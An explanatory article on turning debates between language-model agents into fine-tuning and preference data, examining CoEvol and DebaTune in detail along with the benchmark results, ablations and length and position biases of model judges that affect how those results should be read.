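# Refining training data with debates between language-model agents, and what it costs

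## How debate between models becomes training data

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a unit of roughly three quarters of an English word. Several instances of one model, or of different models, can work on the same problem at once. Each instance is called an agent and has its own prompt and message history. In multi-agent debate, the agents answer or review the same item, read one another's text and respond over one or more rounds. In each round, every agent writes one response. Researchers took up the procedure in 2023 to get better answers to questions. A smaller body of work uses it to produce training data. The agents debate an item once, and developers keep some of the resulting text and train a model on it. The trained model then answers alone, without a new debate each time.

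### Three ways of training a model

Pre-training on large collections of text produces a model that continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that is given "What is the capital of France?" and continues with "What is the capital of Germany?" Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples, most commonly pairs of an instruction and a good response. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but developers mask out the instruction, so the model learns only from the tokens of the response. This stage takes far less computation than pre-training. For OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model, it took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pre-training, according to *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026).

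Preference learning uses comparisons. Its unit is the preference pair, a better and a worse response to the same prompt. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict which response people prefer, and the language model then trains to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and minimises this loss on each pair:

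$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(g_{\text{better}} - g_{\text{worse}})}\right), \qquad g = \ln p_{\text{new}} - \ln p_{\text{old}}$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives a response to the prompt, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy gives it. The difference between their logarithms, $g$, measures how much more likely training has made that response. The setting $\beta$ governs how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as $g$ for the better response rises relative to $g$ for the worse one. Only this gap matters, so the loss can fall even when both responses become less likely. Lambert notes that this often happens in practice, with the probability of the worse response falling further.

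In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score can come from a reward model or, where a question has a known answer, from a simple check. Türkoğlu reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model trained with checks of answer accuracy and output format, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition. With this kind of scoring, the model learns nothing from a question it always or never solves, because every attempt gets the same score. Developers therefore often keep only questions that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single model both to answer alone and to weigh rival answers in a debate. It scores right answers +1 and wrong answers −1, and drops questions on which all sampled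 attempts get the same score, so each remaining question has conflicting answers to debate.

The quality of responses matters most in fine-tuning because the model learns to imitate them token by token, including their mistakes and mannerisms. Türkoğlu describes an experiment where 9,000 conversations produced a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from public instruction data, though better chatbot scores did not reliably mean better knowledge scores. But Lambert observes that models recover from some noise in the fine-tuning data if further training stages follow, and that large sets of model-written examples now work better than small human-written ones on most tasks. So developers will train on model-written text anyway, and debate is one proposed way to improve it.

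### The basic debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that most later work adapts. It requires only the ability to send prompts to a model, not access to the model's internals.

1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. A program copies the other agents' answers into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated response.
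3. Each agent checks the answers it has received and revises its own. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The final answer is the one that most agents give in the last round.

The last step is a majority vote. Voting also works without debate, when one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. This is called self-consistency. Du and colleagues found that their agents almost always converged without a formal count, while *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) specifies a majority vote to close the debate.

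In one of the printed debates, two agents count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent gets 225 through a confused mix of algebra and trial and error, while the second gets the correct answer, 595. After reading the second agent's solution, the first changes its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. Prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers, and Du and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback had made the models too agreeable.

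Three agents debating for two rounds solved 85% of 100 grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 81% for a majority vote and 77% for a single agent. The margins of error were around four points, and debate used more model calls than the vote, so this result is weak evidence about which is the better use of compute. On arithmetic expressions the gap was wider, with 82% for debate and 69% for the vote. The model was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which is far behind current frontier models.

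Agents can agree on a wrong answer. Du and colleagues give an example of a failed debate in which two agents must work out how many toys an hour a factory's fifth worker makes. The correct figure is 18. One agent reaches it in the second round, but both settle on 3.6 in the third.

### Fixed sides and a judge

In the basic debate, every agent has the same instructions. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) instead gives each agent a role prompt, which describes the agent's role before its task. An affirmative debater offers an answer. A negative debater, told to disagree, gives its reasons and its own answer. After each round, a judge ends the debate if it decides that a correct solution has emerged. If it finds none after three rounds, the judge extracts an answer from the whole exchange.

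One test question asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another with three times its radius. The answer is four, not the more obvious three, because travelling around the larger circle adds a turn. A single model still answered three after reviewing its own work. In the debate, the negative side pointed out the extra turn, and the judge chose four. The test had 200 trick questions like this one and again used models from 2023. GPT-3.5 scored 26% alone, 27.5% when it revised its own answers and 37% with debate, still well below the 51% that GPT-4 scored alone.

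More conflict did not always improve the translations. They were worse when debaters were told to disagree on every point than when the instruction was milder, and adding a third or fourth debater also made them worse. The judge may also be biased. When GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it sided with GPT-4 by 136 to 52 when GPT-4 argued the negative side, and by 120 to 77 when it argued the affirmative. Liang and colleagues interpreted this as the judge favouring its own model. But GPT-4 was also the stronger debater, so its wins could be due to favouritism, debating skill or both.

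### Two neighbours that work differently

A single model can also draft an answer, criticise it and rewrite it. This self-revision resembles debate but lacks a second agent's independent attempt. Liang and colleagues argue that once a model is confident in an answer, it stops producing new ideas about it, even when the answer is wrong. On their measure of how much the compared translations differed, self-revision scored 19.3 and debate 49.7. Some of that difference arises because the negative debater is instructed to disagree. Du and colleagues offer clearer evidence. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, self-revision lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64% to 58%, while debate raised it to 71%.

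The other related method is older and was designed to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a zero-sum game in which two agents state answers to a question, then take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents train by playing against copies of themselves, and the hope is that honesty wins because, in the proposal's central claim, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In an idealised mathematical version with perfect players, a judge with modest computing power can settle far harder problems than the judge could check unaided. That version could demand an impractical amount of work from the honest player. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses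 this problem with new rules.

The 2018 game is also a training method, and it uses the human judge's verdict to train the agents. The agents' statements are meant to help the judge, and a trained agent can answer without debating. The 2023 procedures involve no human and do not train the agents on who wins. They produce the debate text itself or the answer at the end of it.

### How the field sorts debate methods

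Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies containing 151 debate methods. They count a method as debate only if two or more AI agents exchange opposing arguments over several rounds while working on the same task. This excludes self-revision and one-way feedback, so a pipeline in which an editor applies a critic's notes without replying would not qualify on a strict reading.

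The survey describes each method by its participants (their personas, roles and underlying models), how they interact (who reads whose text, in what order and in what form) and how they reach agreement. In Du and colleagues' procedure, interchangeable agents write simultaneously and decide collectively, while in Liang and colleagues' procedure, opposed agents speak in turn and a judge decides. The agents decide together in 52% of methods, and a judge decides in 39%. Among the 97 methods with an explicit decision rule, 46% use a majority vote.

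Only 2.0% of the methods in the survey, about three of the 151, train a model on the output of a debate, though the literature search ended in July 2025 and the share may have grown since. Only 3.3% include an editor agent, which composes or polishes a final text. Editing is more useful for training data, which needs finished prose, than for test questions, which need little more than an answer. CoEvol, for example, is designed to produce finished prose and has five roles for editing existing answers.

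### What a debate can supply

An invented example shows what a debate produces that can be kept as training data. Three agents are asked when a library book is due if it is lent for 21 days from 3 March and renewed on the due date for another 14 days. Agents A and C answer 7 April. Agent B answers 8 April because it counted only 30 days in March. In the second round, B reads the others' working, finds its mistake and writes a corrected answer, while A and C keep their answers.

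| What training receives | What this debate supplies | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Edited response | The question with B's corrected answer: the first loan ends on 24 March, and 14 more days lead to 7 April because March has 31 days | Fine-tuning |
| Consensus label | "7 April", the majority answer at the end | Choosing responses for fine-tuning, or scoring attempts in reinforcement learning |
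| Preference pair | B's corrected answer as the better response, B's first answer as the worse | Preference learning |
| Full transcript | The question and all six answers in order, with the slip and its correction | Fine-tuning on how to argue and revise |

An edited response is the simplest of these to use, but it discards the most information about how the agents reached it. A consensus label can replace a known correct answer, which is useful when no answer key exists. Subramaniam and colleagues, for instance, fine-tune only on responses that match the vote. But the consensus can be wrong, and a model trained on the label from the toy-factory debate would learn to answer 3.6.

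Preference pairs need a real difference in quality between the two responses. Lambert describes two open models from 2025 whose developers took the better responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the worse ones from a model with 0.6 billion, reasoning that the gap in quality matters more than which models wrote the text. A debate supplies this gap whenever an answer improves during the exchange, but not when every agent was right from the start. If a model picks the better response, it may choose a revision that only adds words, because such judges tend to favour longer text.

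A debate transcript retains the most information, including the agents' mistakes, and takes the most tokens to train on. Subramaniam and colleagues train critic models on only part of the transcript, the sequence of one agent's answers from first to last. They deliberately include sequences that begin with a wrong answer and end with the majority answer.

### Four tests that recur

Most of the evidence on these systems comes from a handful of benchmarks.

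- MT-Bench puts multi-turn conversations to a model, and a stronger model, usually GPT-4, grades the replies.
- AlpacaEval collects single responses to everyday instructions, and a judge model compares each with a reference model's response; the score is the share of wins.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps and end in one number.
- MATH consists of competition problems at five levels of difficulty.

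GSM8K and MATH have answer keys, so a higher score means more correct answers. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores depend on a model's judgment of the responses. Lambert warns that a few thousand fine-tuning examples can raise these scores without a matching gain in harder abilities. Türkoğlu cites a case in which training on selected conversations raised MT-Bench scores but barely changed scores on a broad knowledge test.

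## Five roles that edit existing answers: CoEvol

Before 2024, developers mostly improved fine-tuning sets by writing harder instructions or by picking the best items out of a large pool. *CoEvol* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2024), presented at the EMNLP conference that November, keeps the instructions and rewrites the answers. It builds on the observation that models of that time often gave less thorough answers than they could have, yet were good at pointing out what a given answer lacked. The pipeline therefore has agents debate the existing answer before an editor rewrites it.

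### The five agents

All five agents are instances of one model. Each has a role prompt of about one sentence, followed by a task prompt. An item consists of an instruction, sometimes an input text that the instruction applies to, and the current answer.

| Agent | Role prompt, in substance | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive debater | An optimist who looks for the best in every situation | The item, then the critical debater's first review | Reasons why the answer is accurate, then an assessment of the other review |
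| Critical debater | A critical thinker who gives feedback and points out concerns | The item, then the positive debater's first review | Suggestions for improving the answer, then an assessment of the other review |
| Advisor | An experienced advisor, expert at summarising and giving advice | The item and all four debate texts | At most three writing suggestions |
| Editor | A professional editor, expert at refining writing | The item and the suggestions | A new answer |
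| Judge | A helpful and precise assistant that checks quality | The instruction, the old answer and the new one | Two verdicts |

The debaters argue over whether the current answer accurately answers the instruction. In the first round, their prompts assign them opposite opinions. The positive debater is told that it thinks the answer is accurate and must give reasons, while the critical debater is told that it thinks the answer is not accurate and must say how to improve it. The critical debater gets the same prompt for good and bad answers, so it will probably find something to change even in a good one.

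In the second round, each debater reads the other's review, with its own first review still in its message history, and assesses how plausible each point is. Both debaters write at the same time, so neither gains from speaking last. Li and colleagues wanted to combine the strengths of two older designs, free discussion and debate with fixed sides. Free discussion needs more participants to produce different views, while fixed sides produce them immediately but can turn into tit-for-tat arguing.

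The advisor picks out the credible ideas from both sides of the debate, without choosing a winner, and condenses them into at most three suggestions. The editor uses these to rewrite the answer, and its prompt includes an instruction to ignore any suggestion beyond its capabilities. Neither the editor nor the judge reads the debate, so it can affect the answer only through the advisor's suggestions.

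### Two verdicts and a stopping rule

The judge compares the old and new answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, then names the better one or calls them equal. Li and colleagues avoided numerical ratings because the models' numbers sometimes contradicted their written comments. The judge compares the answers twice, reversing their order the second time.

In each verdict, an answer earns one point for a win or a tie and none for a loss. A tie gives both answers a point and cancels out, so over the two verdicts

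$$s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}} = \text{wins for the new answer} - \text{wins for the old answer}.$$

The new answer replaces the old one only if this difference is positive, which requires two wins, or one win and one tie. The program then clears every agent's message history and starts a new debate over the new answer. If the difference is zero or negative, the old answer stays and the loop ends. The loop also ends after three iterations, each taking eight model calls.

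The judge is the only agent that can decide an answer needs no change. The advisor is prompted to suggest improvements to the response, and the editor is prompted to write a modified one.

Many items have no input text, and the debaters produced complaints about missing information when the input field was blank, so Li and colleagues wrote a second template without the field. In multi-turn conversations, they kept only the three most recent exchanges as context.

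CoEvol uses only the final answer for fine-tuning. In the terms of the earlier table, it supplies edited responses. An accepted edit and the answer it replaced would also make a preference pair, but Li and colleagues do not train on these pairs.

### The fake-news question

One question in the data is how someone might use machine learning to identify fake news. Li and colleagues print the suggestions and edited answers for this question, but not the debaters' reviews or the judge's verdicts. The original answer lists three things a model could do, one per sentence: look for patterns of deception in articles; take account of sentence structure, language and source; and use natural language processing to detect signs of deception. The third sentence nearly repeats the first.

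In the first round, the positive debater has to defend this answer as accurate and the critical debater has to argue that it is not. After the second round, the advisor writes three suggestions:

1. Give details and examples of algorithms, such as supervised, unsupervised or deep learning.
2. Discuss features that could help train the model, such as linguistic patterns, sentiment or the credibility of sources.
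3. Add examples of successful applications, and address challenges such as the need for large datasets and the risk of bias.

The editor follows all three. Its answer is about 205 words long, compared with about 55 for the original. The editor explains that a model can learn from articles labelled real or fake, which the original left out, and warns that a biased system may flag legitimate news.

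Some of the new material is wrong or vague. The advisor treated supervised and unsupervised learning as algorithms, and the editor copied the mistake. They are broad ways of training a model, and deep learning overlaps with both. The third suggestion asked for successful applications, but the editor wrote only that some platforms analyse news articles and social media posts, without naming any. No agent in the loop looks anything up, so when the advisor asks for facts, the editor can only write what the underlying model learned in training or make up something plausible.

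In the full pipeline, the judge would now compare the 55-word and 205-word answers on criteria that include level of detail. If it chose the longer answer, the next debate would start from that answer.

### Scores after fine-tuning

The first experiment used Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by an older OpenAI model. Li and colleagues drew 9,000 items at random and ran them through CoEvol with a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 in all five roles. They then fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Meta model from 2023. Every model in these experiments is now far less capable than the best current models.

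| Data used to fine-tune LLaMA2-7B | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 random Alpaca items | 2.28 | 8.31 |
| 9,000 Alpaca items selected by GPT-3.5's ratings | 2.86 | 8.38 |
| All 52,000 Alpaca items | 3.94 | 20.15 |
| The 9,000 random items after CoEvol | 4.32 | 43.55 |

Rewriting 9,000 answers raised both scores more than adding 43,000 unedited ones. Selecting items by rating barely changed the AlpacaEval score. Meta's chat version of LLaMA2-7B, which was trained on far more data and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, still scored much higher, at 6.27 and 71.4%.

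Random Alpaca items are easy to improve, so the second experiment started with 6,000 single-turn items and 6,000 multi-turn conversations that DEITA, a selection method, had picked from larger pools. Li and colleagues ran CoEvol once with GPT-3.5 and once with Mixtral, an open model from the company Mistral. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B.

| Selected data | Benchmark | Unedited | CoEvol with GPT-3.5 | CoEvol with Mixtral |
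|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 single-turn | MT-Bench | 6.26 | 6.45 | 6.75 |
| 6,000 single-turn | AlpacaEval | 65.49% | 67.04% | 71.43% |
| 6,000 multi-turn | MT-Bench | 7.03 | 7.16 | 7.22 |
| 6,000 multi-turn | AlpacaEval | 80.08% | 83.54% | 89.76% |

With GPT-3.5 agents, CoEvol raised the AlpacaEval score by 35 points when it edited the random Alpaca data, but by only 1.6 points when it edited the selected single-turn data. The two experiments used different base models, which makes the gains harder to compare, but the judge's decisions are also consistent with a smaller benefit on selected data. The judge rejected the first edit for 23% of the random Alpaca items. When GPT-3.5 filled the roles, it rejected the first edit for 56% of the selected multi-turn items, so the pipeline returned the original answer for more than half of those conversations.

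Li and colleagues did not compare CoEvol with another debate method. They considered DebateGPT, an earlier system that also generates fine-tuning data, but left it out because its code and data were unavailable and its published prompts were incomplete.

### Most of the gain comes from the editor

To find out what each agent contributed, Li and colleagues rewrote the same 9,000 Alpaca items with parts of the pipeline missing and fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on each version. The last column of the table gives the approximate length of each version's fake-news answer.

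| Version of the pipeline | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Words in the fake-news answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched answers | 2.28 | 8.31 | 55 |
| Advisor that cannot read the answer, and editor | 3.49 | 16.38 | 100 |
| Editor alone | 4.05 | 26.15 | 125 |
| Advisor and editor | 4.09 | 30.17 | 180 |
| Debaters, advisor and editor | 4.17 | 38.25 | 205 |
| Full CoEvol, with judge and up to three iterations | 4.32 | 43.55 | not printed |

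On MT-Bench, the editor alone raises the score from 2.28 to 4.05, which is 87% of the total gain. The advisor adds 0.04, the debate 0.08, and the judge with its extra iterations 0.15. The editor-only step involves no cooperation between agents. GPT-3.5 writes an answer to the instruction, replacing an older model's answer. A weak base model then learns from a stronger model's text, which is ordinary distillation.

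The agents other than the editor account for more of the gain on AlpacaEval. The editor contributes about half of the 35-point gain, the debate 8 points, and the judge and iterations another 5. If the debate has a real effect, it shows in these results, but the two benchmarks give different estimates of its size, and AlpacaEval scores were known at the time to be biased toward long answers.

The worst of the rewritten versions gives the advisor the instruction without the answer. The model fine-tuned on it scored 16.38%, compared with 26.15% when the editor worked without advice. The fake-news item may explain why. With no answer to review, the advisor treated the question as a project to carry out and first suggested researching the common characteristics of fake news. The editor then wrote an answer about researching fake news. An extra role can therefore make the data worse, although Li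 and colleagues conclude that each agent's participation improves performance.

The last row of the table adds a judge and further iterations together, so we can't separate the value of rejecting bad edits from the value of editing more often. The table also has no simpler version that makes as many model calls as the full pipeline, such as an editor and judge that repeat without debate.

### Longer answers and judges that favour length

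In the fake-news column, the longer answers have higher scores. One item is weak evidence, but the averages fit the same pattern. CoEvol lengthened the Alpaca answers from an average of 56 tokens to 165. The selected single-turn answers grew from 525 tokens to 600 with GPT-3.5 and 669 with Mixtral, and the multi-turn answers grew from 282 to 335 and 465, respectively. Mixtral wrote longer answers than GPT-3.5 in both sets, and its data also gave higher scores.

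The advice explains why the answers grow. Li and colleagues extracted the main verb and its object from each suggestion for the Alpaca items. Among the most frequent pairs, 46% had a verb such as "provide", "include" or "add", and another 18% had "enhance" or "enrich". The debaters argue about whether an answer is accurate, but the editor mostly receives requests for more material.

GPT-4 grades both benchmarks, and model judges often show length bias, a preference for longer responses regardless of quality. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) explains that researchers can detect this bias by padding a response without adding information and checking whether the judge now prefers it. The survey also describes concreteness bias, where a judge favours specific details, such as numbers, technical terms or cited authorities, even if they are wrong.

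A judge with this bias would reward a reply that Li and colleagues present as an example of a more comprehensive and helpful answer. Asked for the largest star in our galaxy, both fine-tuned models answer VY Canis Majoris, and the CoEvol model adds that if the Sun were a small grape, the star would be the size of a basketball. Astronomers estimate that VY Canis Majoris is more than a thousand times as wide as the Sun, so at that scale it should be more than ten metres across.

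It is hard to say how far length alone can move an AlpacaEval score. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that a new prompt raised GPT-4's own win rate from 50% to 70.16% with no further training. It also reports that responses with more information win more often, provided they are not undesirable in other ways, so some of the preference for length may be a sensible preference for content. Li and colleagues similarly argue that length partly reflects how comprehensive an answer is, which seems fair for three-sentence Alpaca answers.

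*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (April 2024) had already introduced a correction for this problem. It predicts which response the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long, and the corrected scores agree better with human preferences. CoEvol's results use the uncorrected score, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 26% to 44% would remain after the correction.

Later studies disagree about how strong length bias is in newer judges.

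- Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used pairs in which one response was nearly three times as long but no better, so that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter text.
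- Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench answers and found almost no correlation between length and verdict, at most 0.011. They used a single grading prompt and limit the finding to it.
- Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, though the average gap was only 13 or 14 words. When every summary had to stay close to a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%.

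The type of pair may explain much of the disagreement. MT-Bench answers come from models of very different ability, so a judge can compare them on much besides length. Zarei and colleagues' summaries are near-paraphrases of one another, and Soumik's pairs have the same content by design. An answer and its edited version are probably more like these similar pairs, at least after the first iteration.

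Length bias can enter CoEvol at two points. The judge inside the loop may accept an edit because it is longer, and GPT-4 may then rate the trained model higher because that model has learned to write longer answers. Both errors raise the reported scores.

### What swapping the order can fix

CoEvol uses a second verdict because of position bias, a preference for whichever answer appears in a particular place. Zarei and colleagues measured this bias by showing judges each pair of length-matched summaries in both orders and forcing a choice. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the same position both times in 53% of pairs, contradicting itself about which summary was better. The most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120b, did so in 24%. Judges usually favoured the position next to the article, which could be first or second depending on where the article appeared in the prompt. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges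 rely on position when they can find little difference in quality.

Other 2026 measurements of position bias are lower. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first position's share of wins differed from one half, and found gaps from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Qwen also gave nearly identical verdicts when it repeated a comparison, so a judge can be very consistent and still badly biased. Soumik found negligible position bias in all five judges on pairs of identical responses. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the judges inside CoEvol, are older than nearly all of these models.

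If CoEvol's judge always favoured the first position, each answer would win once and the loop would stop. Strong position bias therefore makes CoEvol reject good edits, but does not make it accept bad ones. A milder bias can make it accept an edit that is only as good as the original. If the judge prefers the edit when it comes first but calls a tie when it comes second, CoEvol counts the win and the tie as a success and replaces the answer. Soumik's stricter version of order swapping accepts a winner only if the judge picks it in both orders, and records a tie otherwise.

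Letting the judge call a tie also helps. When Zarei and colleagues did this and had the judge reflect on each criterion, contradictions between its verdicts in the two orders fell by 44 to 65%. CoEvol's judge can call a tie, but it must give its verdict before it explains the comparison. Because a model generates text in order, the explanation can't affect the verdict.

Swapping does nothing about length, because the longer answer is still the longer one in both orders.

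### Human ratings and the reasoning score

Li and colleagues also had human raters score the replies that two versions of Mistral-7B gave to 50 AlpacaEval questions. One version was trained on the selected data and the other on the same data after CoEvol had edited it using Mixtral. The CoEvol version won 14 comparisons, lost 8 and tied 28. GPT-4's judgments on the same questions were similar, with 12 wins, 5 losses and 33 ties.

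The results favour CoEvol, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. If the two models were equally good and each decided comparison were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as the human raters' 14 to 8 in 22 decided comparisons would occur about 29% of the time, and one at least as uneven as GPT-4's 12 to 5 about 14% of the time. With the same proportions of wins, losses and ties, chance would become an unlikely explanation only with well over 100 questions. More than half of the human comparisons were ties, which suggests that the raters saw no clear difference in quality for most questions.

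MT-Bench sorts its questions into eight subjects, and the scores by subject show where the multi-turn CoEvol model improved.

| Subject | First reply, before | First reply, after | Second reply, before | Second reply, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 7.80 | 9.50 | 8.50 | 8.40 |
| Code | 5.80 | 6.90 | 4.60 | 5.00 |
| Science and engineering | 8.70 | 9.00 | 8.60 | 8.25 |
| Humanities | 9.50 | 9.70 | 9.50 | 9.80 |
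| Mathematics | 4.40 | 4.60 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Writing | 9.30 | 9.40 | 7.40 | 7.70 |
| Extracting information | 7.60 | 7.70 | 7.40 | 6.90 |
| Reasoning | 5.70 | 5.00 | 5.20 | 5.11 |
| Average | 7.35 | 7.73 | 6.71 | 6.73 |

Almost all of the gain is in the first reply, even though this model was trained on multi-turn conversations. More than half of the net improvement in that reply comes from roleplay, where elaboration is welcome and a judge has little to check. The reasoning score fell from 5.70 to 5.00 in the first reply and fell slightly in the second, while the mathematics score hardly changed. MT-Bench has only ten questions per subject, so two or three answers could account for a difference of 0.7, and the rise of 1.1 in code should be read with the same caution. Still, one would expect this pattern from a pipeline that adds detail and cannot check solutions. Neither experiment included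 a test with an answer key, such as GSM8K, which might have settled the question.

### One model in every role, and a simpler loop

Li and colleagues list the use of one model for all five agents as a limitation. The agents have the same gaps in knowledge and the same preferences, so their biases may accumulate over the loop. If the advisor makes a factual error, the debaters and the judge will probably make it too, as with the supposed algorithms in the fake-news answer. The Mixtral experiment used Mixtral in every role, so it did not test a mix of models. Li and colleagues also did not test stronger models of the day, such as GPT-4, as agents because of time and cost.

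No re-run of CoEvol's ablation with newer models appears to have been published. The nearest later evidence comes from *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which has one model write feedback on an answer, refine it, and judge whether the new version is better. This repeats until the model prefers the old version or has made ten refinements. The Meta paper does not cite CoEvol or compare its method with it, but its loop is close to the missing version with an editor and a judge and no debaters.

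Cayir and colleagues applied the loop to answers in TULU, a public fine-tuning set of much higher quality than Alpaca, and trained two Llama models on the results. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AlpacaEval score rose from 79.3% with the original answers to 84.8% with the refined ones, and the MT-Bench score rose from 6.9 to 7.5. These gains are about as large as CoEvol's on selected data. The models and data differ too much for a direct comparison, but a simple loop can evidently produce such gains without a debate.

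Their tests also isolate the judge's effect, which CoEvol's ablation does not. GPT-4 compared the version with a judge against a pipeline that refined every answer without checking. The version with a judge won about half of the comparisons after one or two refinements and up to 72.5% after more. Unchecked refinement made answers steadily wordier. The loop with a judge could also shorten text, and it cut the average length of deliberately long-winded answers by 52%. Conciseness is one of this judge's criteria, whereas CoEvol's judge has a criterion for level of detail and none that favours brevity.

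One task, finding the acronym for a title, had answers that a program could check. Refined answers were correct 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for a single attempt by the same model. This result does not depend on a judge's preferences, but forming acronyms is very different from answering the open-ended questions in most fine-tuning data.

The judge becomes less reliable as the answers improve. When Cayir and colleagues repeated its comparisons with the answers' positions shuffled, the judge always preferred the first refinement to the original answer. Its agreement with its earlier choices fell to 80% within four refinements. When it compared the last accepted answer with the one it had rejected, agreement was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model could no longer tell whether its own edits helped. Cayir and colleagues suggest having several judges vote or using a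 different model for the late refinements.

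## Opposed speakers on contested questions: DebaTune

CoEvol's debaters take fixed sides for one round, and their material goes into a single improved answer. A contested question may have no single answer to improve. *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by a different team, gives the example of a user who wants to argue against mandatory organ donation and mentions a religious objection. Vicuna 7B, a small open chat model from 2023, tried to convince this user that donation is good. The paper's system, DebaTune, has two agents argue opposite sides and trains a model on the resulting statements, so that it can argue whichever side a user asks for.

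### One debate for each statement

The topics come partly from existing argument datasets and partly from a new collection covering subjects such as education, economics and health. Li, Chen and colleagues removed near-duplicates by hand and reworded the rest so that each topic had a clear side for and against. This left 710 topics, 630 for training and 80 for testing. GPT-3.5 then wrote five one-sentence arguments for each side of each topic, of which the standard version uses three. That makes 3,780 training examples, each from its own debate between two GPT-3.5 agents:

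1. The first agent writes a statement supporting the given argument.
2. The second agent, which holds the opposite stance, looks for logical flaws, asks questions and offers counter-evidence.
3. The first agent answers and refines its statement, and the second responds again.
4. The first agent reads the exchange and writes a final statement.

Only the final statement of each debate is used for training, as the response to an instruction containing the topic, the stance and the one-sentence argument. The opposing statement comes from a separate debate that starts from an argument for the other side. With two rounds, each example takes five model calls. There is no judge, and the agents don't have to agree.

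Ignoring the outcome of the debate makes sense here. In mathematics, *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that majority answers from debates worked about as well as true answers for training. On opinion questions, however, a consensus label would mostly record what the models answered before the debate. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) had recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 political and social questions, and their final choice matched their first in 92 to 97% of comparisons. Reported agreement depended heavily on tone. Agents told to seek common ground reported strong agreement in 71 to 96% of replies, compared with 10 to 19% for agents told to stress-test positions.

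### Keeping to the stance

GPT-4 graded the trained models on quality and on what Li, Chen and colleagues call controllability, which is how strictly a statement keeps to the requested side. To grade quality, it compared pairs of statements in both orders, using the same four criteria as CoEvol's judge. To grade controllability, it estimated how much of a statement's text supported or opposed the topic, without being given the assigned stance.

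The table compares versions of LLaMA2 7B with Vicuna. The quality score is wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, plus 1. A version that wins as often as it loses scores 1, and one that wins every time scores 2.

| Training data | Quality against Vicuna | On stance when arguing for | On stance when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna's own chat data | 1.00 | 90.0% | 79.6% |
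| Statements written without debate | 1.64 | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| One-round debate | 1.79 | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Two-round debate | 1.81 | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| Three-round debate | 1.79 | 96.7% | 96.3% |

As with CoEvol, most of the quality gain comes from ordinary distillation, before any debate. Debate mainly helps the model keep to its assigned stance, and almost entirely when it has to argue against a proposition. Across the 480 test statements, the number that strayed from that stance fell from about 58 without debate to about 15 with two rounds, and one round achieves most of that reduction.

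That effect is larger and more specific than any in CoEvol's ablation, but the comparison lacks a version that makes the extra calls without an opponent, such as a single agent that drafts a statement, lists the objections itself and rewrites. Some of the gain may also come from the debaters' system prompt, which tells them to hold their stance.

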